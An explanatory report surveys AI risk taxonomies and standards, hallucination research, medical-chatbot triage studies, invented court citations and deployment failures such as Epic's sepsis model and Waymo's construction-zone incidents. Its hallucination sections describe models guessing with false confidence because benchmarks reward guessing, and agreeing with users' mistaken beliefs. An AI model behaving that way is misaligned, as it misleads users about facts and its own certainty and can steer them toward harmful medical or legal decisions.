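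Records of events can still improve a list of conditions. Steimers and Schneider drew up their list of risk sources from research literature and work on certification. They then checked it against fatal accidents, asking whether an assessment based on the list would have had to address the technical faults that investigators later found. Some accidents involved weak hardware, which was missing from the list, so they added it. ISO and IEC are also developing a standard for reporting events, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, which is at an early stage.

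### The AI Act and its missing standard

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reduces the Act's list of high-risk uses to five elements: the domain, the purpose, the system's capability, its user and the person subject to it. One of the paper's examples is the face check Uber used to verify its drivers, which was probably high-risk because it affected their employment. The same face-matching software could fall outside the category if it only sorted holiday photos.

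The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was still a draft in autumn 2026. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on a German version, *AI Risk Management* (2026), until 11 November. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the deadline for the full set of standards under the Act has passed.

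To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip its final formal vote if the comment stage ends in approval. Comments from that stage then have to wait for the next version. This is a drawback because commenters are often the ones who notice a missing hazard.

The European draft standard prEN 18228 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and uses the word "hazards" for what providers must identify, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. DIN adds that the draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO/IEC 23894 is intended for that, so the draft cannot simply copy it. The draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels, so two providers could find the same hazard in similar systems and disagree about whether to sell them.

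### Formal vocabularies for the Act

Golpayegani and colleagues built two vocabularies that let computers read and compare descriptions of AI risk. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes for concepts such as "AI system", "risk source" and "impact", and defines the relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific classes under these general concepts. These include 118 purposes and 44 risk sources, but only 4 consequences and 5 impacts.

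AIRO separates a consequence, the direct outcome of a risk, from an impact, the effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment. In the Uber case, one could call the failure to recognise a driver the consequence and the loss of work the impact. Golpayegani and colleagues separated the two partly because ISO's definitions centre on the organisation, while the Act focuses on the people a system affects. With descriptions in this form, a regulator could search thousands of systems for a particular risk source without guessing which words each company had used.

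So far the evidence shows that the vocabularies can express such cases. Golpayegani and colleagues modelled three, one invented and two from the AIAAIC repository. They did not test whether two people describing the same system would choose the same terms. Others have found AIRO useful. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 63 works that cite it and found that 22 reused the ontology itself, including work at IBM.

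### NIST's generative AI profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024 as a voluntary companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a system presents with confidence
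- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and automation bias
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, such as using other companies' data or software without being able to trace it

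The profile's twelve risks are of different kinds. Environmental damage is a harm, confabulation is something a system does, and an untraceable component is a condition much like those in ISO/IEC 23894. The profile also links each risk to characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as "valid and reliable" or "accountable and transparent", which play roughly the same role as ISO's objectives.

Several of the definitions compare what a person can do with an AI system to what they could already do without it, which is close to the idea of uplift. NIST's profile describes the weapons risk in terms of easier access to dangerous information, and information security partly in terms of lower barriers to cyberattacks. Incident schemes that record "malicious use" don't include this comparison. The profile doesn't measure the difference, but an assessor using the profile is expected to look for it.

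NIST has also mapped its general framework to ISO/IEC 42001. The mapping pairs management procedures, such as setting a risk tolerance and carrying out a risk assessment, so it helps little in matching the twelve risks to ISO's seven sources. The general framework may also change, since the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

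### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the small group whose effects could spread widely through society. The chapter divides the sources of that risk into three groups.

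Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, manipulating people, and carrying out long plans without supervision. Propensities are what a model tends to do, such as hallucinating, showing discriminatory bias, or performing unreliably. Affordances, which the Code groups with other sources, concern the circumstances in which people use the model, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight, how easily somebody can remove its safeguards, and the number of users.

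The division is useful because different people can act on each group. A developer can train a model to hallucinate less, which changes a propensity. Removing a tool changes an affordance without changing the model. Counting users as a source of risk also brings in exposure directly. In the invented lender example, the rise from 1,000 to 100,000 decisions a day would count as a change in affordances, not in the model's capabilities or propensities.

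The Code treats capability as a source of risk, so it covers cases that ISO's seven sources mostly miss. The ISO list is largely about deficiencies, such as poor data, faulty hardware or inexperience. If a well-tested model running on sound hardware gives a criminal the malware they requested, it is hard to say which of the seven sources is present, but the Code clearly covers the case. However, the Code's entries on self-replication would be of little use to an ordinary company assessing a modest scheduling tool.

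The Code also separates these sources from the main outcomes it addresses, which are four risks that every company covered by the chapter must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Hallucination and bias are listed as sources but are not among the four. A company would have to consider bias mainly where it contributes to a larger risk, so a factor's inclusion in the Code is weak evidence of how much attention the Code requires for everyday cases of it.

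### ISO's draft for generative AI

An early draft of ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* marks each risk source as unchanged from conventional AI, refined, worse or new. "Generated contents" is new, because these systems can invent claims. "Malicious use" is an older source, marked as both refined and worse. The draft also lists "unreasonable accountability of stakeholders", which means making somebody responsible for a risk they cannot control. In its example, the developer of a model would struggle to manage malicious users, while the company running the service can do more.

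The older list has some gaps because ISO/IEC 23894 was drafted before ChatGPT was released. National standards bodies were already voting on the final draft when Deussen presented the text on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The generative AI guidance had reached the committee draft stage by May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026), and its list could still change.

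### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers have also compiled catalogues from other people's lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the largest one discussed here, the AI Risk Repository. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Each entry links to the document it came from, so one risk can appear many times under different names. A risk with many entries is one that many authors have written about, which doesn't mean that it often leads to harm.

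MIT sorts the entries in two ways. The causal taxonomy asks whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain taxonomy has seven subject areas, divided into 24 subdomains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors
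5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental risks
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The arrest over Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" shows how this classification works. The timing is after deployment, and the translation error was presumably unintentional. The entity is less clear, because software made the error and police officers made the arrest. The domain is even harder to settle, because the case could fit false information, lack of capability or, if the software translated Arabic worse than other languages, unequal performance across groups. A person searching the repository could try all three domains, but counting cases would require choosing one.

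The taxonomies are still useful for finding gaps. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT researchers, working with CSET, mapped more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. Shared headings make it possible to check which risks these documents cover, even if some headings overlap.

### The AI Standards Lab catalogue

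Gipiškis and colleagues, working as part of the AI Standards Lab, object that MIT's domains mix causes with effects. The seventh domain, system failures, mainly lists causes, while others describe what happens to people. Their own 2024 catalogue lists risk sources and countermeasures for general-purpose AI. They note that their "risk sources" correspond to what MIT calls "risks".

In an appendix, they propose one taxonomy for harms and another for the dimensions of a risk source. The taxonomy of harms distinguishes direct harms, which come from a system's outputs or actions, from side effects such as the energy that data centres use. The other taxonomy describes each risk source along five dimensions:

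| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional or partially intentional |
| Entity | Human, AI or a combination |
| Failure dynamics | An isolated failure, or a failure of the wider system |
| Technical attributes | The AI's capabilities, or its inadequacy |
| Stage | Before or after deployment |

Failure dynamics is the most interesting addition. In the 2010 "Flash Crash", share prices briefly collapsed, partly because several trading algorithms reacted to one another. Each algorithm was working as intended, so a search for a faulty component would have found nothing. MIT's causal taxonomy has no equivalent question, though its domain taxonomy has a subdomain for risks from several AI systems acting together.

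Separating the two taxonomies removes some confusion. Biased training data is a risk source and discrimination is a harm, so a case no longer has to be filed under one or the other. However, the list of harms includes "automated decision-making" and "cyberattacks", which are activities that may not harm anyone. The options within each dimension are also meant to be mutually exclusive, but Gipiškis and colleagues concede that a false answer could count either as a capability for fiction or as an inability to be truthful. They conclude that there is no obvious best way to organise such a list and that its completeness matters more. That would be poor advice for anyone using the list to count, but it is reasonable for a checklist, where a duplicate wastes a few minutes and an omission could do much more damage.

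### How the documents treat the six factors

In the table, "named" means that a document lists the factor, or something close to it, as a risk or a source of risk. "Objective" means that the document lists the corresponding quality as something to protect. The last column covers only the appendix taxonomies of Gipiškis and colleagues, not their full catalogue. ISO/IEC 42001 has no column because it has the same headings as ISO/IEC 23894.

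| Factor | ISO/IEC 23894 | NIST AI 600-1 | Code of Practice | MIT domains | AI Standards Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading outputs | Omitted | Named: confabulation | Named: tendency to hallucinate | Named: false or misleading information | Named as a harm: misinformation |
| Poor robustness | Objective: robustness | Objective: valid and reliable; attacks named under information security | Named: unreliable performance | Named: lack of capability or robustness | Named: a type of technical failure |
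| Use outside the intended context | Named: reuse | Omitted as a heading | Omitted | Partly: overreliance and unsafe use | Omitted |
| Discriminatory effects | Objective: fairness | Named: harmful bias | Named: discriminatory bias | Named: discrimination; unequal performance | Named as a harm, with biased data as a source |
| Lowered barriers to harmful acts | Omitted | Named: easier access to weapons information and cyberattacks | Named: dangerous capabilities | Partly: malicious actors; dangerous capabilities | Partly: capabilities combined with human intent |
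| Loss of human accountability | Objective: accountability | Partly: value chain; also an objective | Partly: level of human oversight | Partly: lack of transparency; governance failure | Omitted |

Treating a factor as an objective rather than a source of risk changes what a company has to investigate. If a list names "discriminatory bias" as a source, the company can test for it directly. If "fairness" is listed as an objective instead, the company has to work out what might undermine it, which could include the training data, the degree of automation or the choice of setting. This takes more work but may reveal a cause that a test of the model would miss.

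None of the published lists in the table includes loss of accountability as a separate source of risk. The nearest entries are about opacity or oversight, but a system can be explainable and closely supervised while nobody has the authority to correct its mistakes. Leone de Castris treats lack of accountability as a hazard that can result from problems in the model, such as poor explainability. ISO's draft for generative AI comes closer with its entry on badly assigned responsibility.

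Use outside the intended context is almost absent from the lists for generative and general-purpose AI, partly because a general-purpose model has no narrow task to depart from. A company that builds a product on such a model can still give that product an intended purpose. If a hospital started using an office chatbot to sort patients by urgency, an assessor would find the problem under "reuse" in ISO/IEC 23894. The nearest entry in MIT's domains is "overreliance and unsafe use", which focuses on the staff's trust in the chatbot much more than on the manager's decision to use it on the ward.

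## How do false or misleading outputs lead to harm?

A misleading output usually causes harm in four steps. The system produces an error, the error looks credible, a person relies on it, and somebody acts on it before anyone checks it.

A British case from 2026 went through all four. A senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The precedent was credible because an invented case reference looks just like a real one. The prosecutor relied on it in a dispute before the High Court, where two judges called the explanation for the mistake "unsatisfactory". Looking up the case beforehand would have prevented the mistake.

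Li and colleagues found hallucination in 56 of their 499 generative AI incidents. In the court cases among those 56, they concluded that the harm required both the false output and the user's failure to check it. Hallucination was the failure they most often linked to harm to the system's own users, although most incidents in their data hurt people who had not used the system.

### Four kinds of misleading output

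Fabrication means inventing something that does not exist, such as a court case. It is the easiest kind to expose, because a search for the case will find nothing.

Outdated or incomplete information is harder to spot because each statement may be true, or may have been true once. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives the example of a real judgment that a later court has overturned. A search will find the judgment, but to learn that it was overturned, the lawyer also needs a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have rejected a case. Hicks also cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from a client's earlier filings. A reader who doesn't know those arguments won't notice that they are missing.

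False confidence concerns how a system presents an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Someone who asked only once would have seen a precise date and no sign of doubt.

The fourth kind is agreement with a user's mistake. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with invented patients, some of whom mentioned that family or friends had played down their symptoms. In borderline cases, these comments raised the odds of a changed recommendation about twelvefold (with a wide margin of error, from roughly 4 to 37), and most changes were towards less urgent care. Such agreement is dangerous because a user who already holds the mistaken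 belief has little reason to question the answer.

A single answer can combine several kinds of false or misleading output. For example, an AI system might invent a legal precedent, use it to support a lawyer's mistaken view of the law, and present it without any hint of doubt.

### Why models guess

Models produce false outputs partly because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but people's birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If somebody's birthday never appears in the text, the model can still produce a date in the right format, but nothing it has learned makes the correct date more likely than the others.

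Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing an answer with a simpler task, sorting answers into valid and invalid ones. Half the answers in the sorting task are real examples and half are random errors. The model sorts them by how probable it considers each one. They prove that:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − miscalibration

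A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones is tiny. Pretraining also tends to keep miscalibration small, meaning that the model's probabilities stay close to the frequencies in the training text. If the facts have no pattern, the model will be bad at sorting valid answers from wrong ones, and because the other two quantities are small, its error rate must be high. A model that always declined to answer would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated because its output would no longer resemble the training text.

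A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others never appear. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

This doesn't fully explain invented references. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models often invent books and articles, even though real ones tend to be mentioned repeatedly. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. The same could be true of court cases.

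Later training is supposed to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how developers score models. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1, while an error and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

A model scores 0 if it declines to answer, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, is above zero. If a date has a 30% chance of being correct, the expected score for guessing is 0.3 points.

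Now suppose that an error costs *L* points. The expected score for answering becomes:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, so the model that is 30% sure should decline, because answering would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

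Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces guessing can appear to make a model worse.

### What happens when a model may decline

Kalai and colleagues demonstrated this with four models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly and wrongly, without and with this check. The share answered wrongly was calculated from the published results as accuracy minus the score that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer.

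| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced errors by 30 points and correct answers by 7 points. Most users would probably prefer that result, but it would lower the model's score in a ranking by accuracy.

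They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. Stating the rule was not enough by itself. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by declining every question, which is strong evidence of false confidence.

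The experiment changed the instructions and the answering procedure, but not the training. So it doesn't show that new scoring rules would lead developers to build models that guess less, although that seems likely if developers care about the scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

Like scoring, training on human ratings pushes models towards misleading answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. This preference is a better explanation than scoring for why models agree with users' mistakes.

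Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a calculator and a database of answers could avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims seem compatible, since a model that declines to answer doesn't match the truth but doesn't mislead anyone either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can decline to answer them.

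### Error rates of newer models

The website Live in the Future lists May 2026 results for AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate is probably a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6%. The hallucination rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were 50% and 36%. All three models now have successors.

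These figures don't measure how often ordinary answers are wrong, because the tests favour obscure facts. One SimpleQA question, for example, is about when the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. Letting a system look things up reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents.

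### Members of the public with medical questions

A poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested how well such decisions turn out. Doctors wrote descriptions of ten everyday medical situations for a study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave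 600 responses.

When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without the chatbots had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many people who received a correct suggestion then left it out of their answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, but only 34% of the suggestions were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

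Some of the advice was also dangerous. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Also, nobody in the study was ill. Newer models would probably give better advice, but it is less clear that they would get people to describe their symptoms fully or choose the right suggestion.

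The study of ChatGPT Health tested a newer product but involved no human users. It used 60 written cases under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but for some cases of impending respiratory failure it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the failures measured depend partly on how the questions are asked. Results vary a lot between tests. In one condition of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but put fewer than half of all cases at the right level of urgency. A chatbot can avoid missing emergencies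 by sending too many people to hospital, so a low rate of missed emergencies does not by itself show that its advice is good.

### Doctors who can see the sources

Expertise might help people catch errors, especially if they can see where an answer came from. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

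CORA helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

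These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support. Wrong answers with convincing sources may have come up on harder questions, where physicians were already less sure of themselves. Still, the physicians were using a sensible cue, whether a source seemed to support the answer, rather than accepting everything the system produced, as simple automation bias would predict. On the questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a source supported its answer and 65.8% when none did. The cue works most of the time, but it fails when a wrong answer comes with a convincing source.

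### Invented citations in court

The largest public record of people acting on fabricated outputs is Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false AI material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a separate British tracker that reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

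The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 of the 2,334 cases. If Charlotin dates cases by decision, those 944 were decided before 2026. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin would have found roughly 230 of them later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. The fourth quarter was also little more than half over, but at the same pace it would end with about 200 cases, still a large drop.

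A real decline could have causes other than better models. Lawyers have had three years of well-publicised sanctions to learn from, and the UNC Law Library mentions new court rules that require filers to verify their citations. But AI use in legal work has grown. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grew while cases fell, cases per use fell even faster.

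Subtler errors may not appear in these counts. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who, after the other side complained of invented quotations, admitted using AI without checking the citations. The lawyer's corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software can confirm that those cases exist, but somebody has to read them to discover that they don't support the argument.

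### Would better accuracy solve the problem?

The fall in court cases, if it is real, suggests that better models reduce harm. The main worry is that people check less when errors become rare. In the invented lender example, reviewers missed 2 of the system's 10 errors a day before the lender expanded. If a better model halved the errors to 5 a day, but the reviewers caught only half of them because they now seldom found any, they would miss 2.5 a day, slightly more than before.

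This effect has a limit. In the example, reviewers originally missed one error in five, so even if they stopped checking altogether, the share they missed could grow only fivefold. A model that cut errors by more than a factor of five would therefore leave fewer uncaught errors per decision, however careless the reviewers became. Small improvements can increase harm, but very large ones can do so only if the lender also uses the system for many more decisions or the remaining errors do more damage.

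It is unclear whether people check less as errors become rarer in these settings. Neither Bean and colleagues nor Chanda and colleagues varied how often the system was wrong, which a direct test would require. The physicians' results do show that experts miss errors with convincing sources far more often than errors without them. If better models mainly remove the obvious errors, reviewers would catch a smaller share of the rest even if they checked as carefully as before.

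In the study of the public, many participants didn't use a correct suggestion that was on their screen. Fewer false suggestions would have made the correct one easier to choose, but people would still have forgotten to mention some symptoms.

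## Why do systems that passed their tests fail in use?

A test shows how a system performs on the cases in the test. The system can still fail at its intended task if real cases differ from the tested ones, if dangerous cases are too rare to have come up during testing, or if somebody looks for inputs that break it. Sometimes the software contains a mistake that nobody checked for.

### The Epic sepsis model

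Epic, a US company that makes software for hospital records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

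In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

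Part of the gap seems to come from timing. When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the figure rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. By then, doctors often already know the patient has sepsis. A test that gives credit for late warnings therefore doesn't measure what the hospital needs, even if the patients are the same.

Accuracy would have been no better as a measure, because few patients develop sepsis. The model classified roughly 80% of hospital stays correctly, but a model that never gave an alert would have classified about 93% correctly. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

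### How an average hides a weak spot

Suppose a system is 99% accurate on 98% of cases and 50% accurate on the remaining 2%. Its average accuracy is:

0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.9802

A buyer who sees "98% accurate" has no reason to suspect that the system does no better than chance on some cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it makes 98 errors on the 9,800 easy ones and 100 errors on the 200 hard ones, so more than half of its errors fall on one case in fifty. (If the hard cases all come from one group of people, the average also hides an unequal error rate.)

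The average also depends on how many hard cases there are, as the table shows for the same unchanged system.

| Share of hard cases | Average accuracy | Errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 198 |
| 10% | 94.1% | 590 |
| 100% | 50.0% | 5,000 |

Distribution shift means that the cases a system meets in use differ from those in training and testing. If hard cases make up 2% of the test but 10% of real use, errors can triple. Real use can also include kinds of cases that the test did not, and the developer then has no accuracy figure for them.

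Drift is a shift that happens after deployment, usually gradually but sometimes within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined Epic's model in the weeks around the start of the pandemic. Nobody had changed the model, but daily alerts rose by 43% while the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Covid can itself cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but staff still had many more to deal with.

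### Rare cases

A random test of 1,000 cases would include about 20 of the hard cases in the example, enough to notice a problem if somebody looks at them separately. A rarer situation that comes up once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of not appearing in the test at all. The invented lender, which makes 100,000 decisions a day, would encounter it about ten times a day.

A system can pass every test and still make many errors in use. One with an error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test cases without an error. At 100,000 decisions a day, it would make about 300 errors daily.

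Developers can add a rare situation to a test only if they have thought of it. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has had to correct how its cars respond to several specific situations. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, its cars could slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. School buses are common, but the cars did this only in certain circumstances. A test that includes a common scene can still miss an uncommon combination of circumstances within it.

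### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody chose in order to make a system fail. Average accuracy is almost irrelevant against such inputs, because the attacker decides which cases the system gets. In the example, an attacker who knew how to produce the hard cases could submit only those, as in the bottom row of the table.

Hoffmann cites experiments in which researchers exploited flaws in Tesla's Autopilot to make the car accelerate and veer into the oncoming lane. In another case, which required no technical skill, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search then put those pictures at the top of the results for that phrase. The product doesn't exist, so no genuine results competed with them. Ordinary users almost never searched for the phrase, so ordinary testing would have been unlikely to cover it.

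Developers can't always fix these weaknesses the way they fix flaws in other software. Hoffmann explains that there may be no effective patch, or the patch may make the model worse at its normal work. A defence against one attack often fails against a similar one. Hoffmann therefore advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, and to avoid basing an essential decision on a single input.

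### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

The Arkansas algorithm failed without any unusual or hostile input. It set each person's hours of care from their answers to a health questionnaire. Many recipients' hours fell drastically even though their health and needs hadn't changed since the year before. The errors affected more than 19% of recipients and came to light only through litigation.

Working out the hours of 20 randomly chosen recipients by hand would have had a 98.5% chance of finding at least one error, because errors were this common. The sudden cuts for people whose condition hadn't changed and the complaints were also clues. The basic step of comparing some results with the correct answers was either missing or badly done, so better statistical methods would have added little.

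Hoffmann recommends that deployers set up complaint procedures in which a person reviews the decision. Courts can also correct such errors, but only for people with the money and time to sue. In Arkansas, a complaint procedure would also have let the agency monitor the system, if it had looked for patterns in the complaints instead of answering each one separately.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

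In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the May entries to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

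Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems by updating their software, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. But Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Some of the autumn incidents involved a newer generation of the system, so they may have had different causes from those in May.

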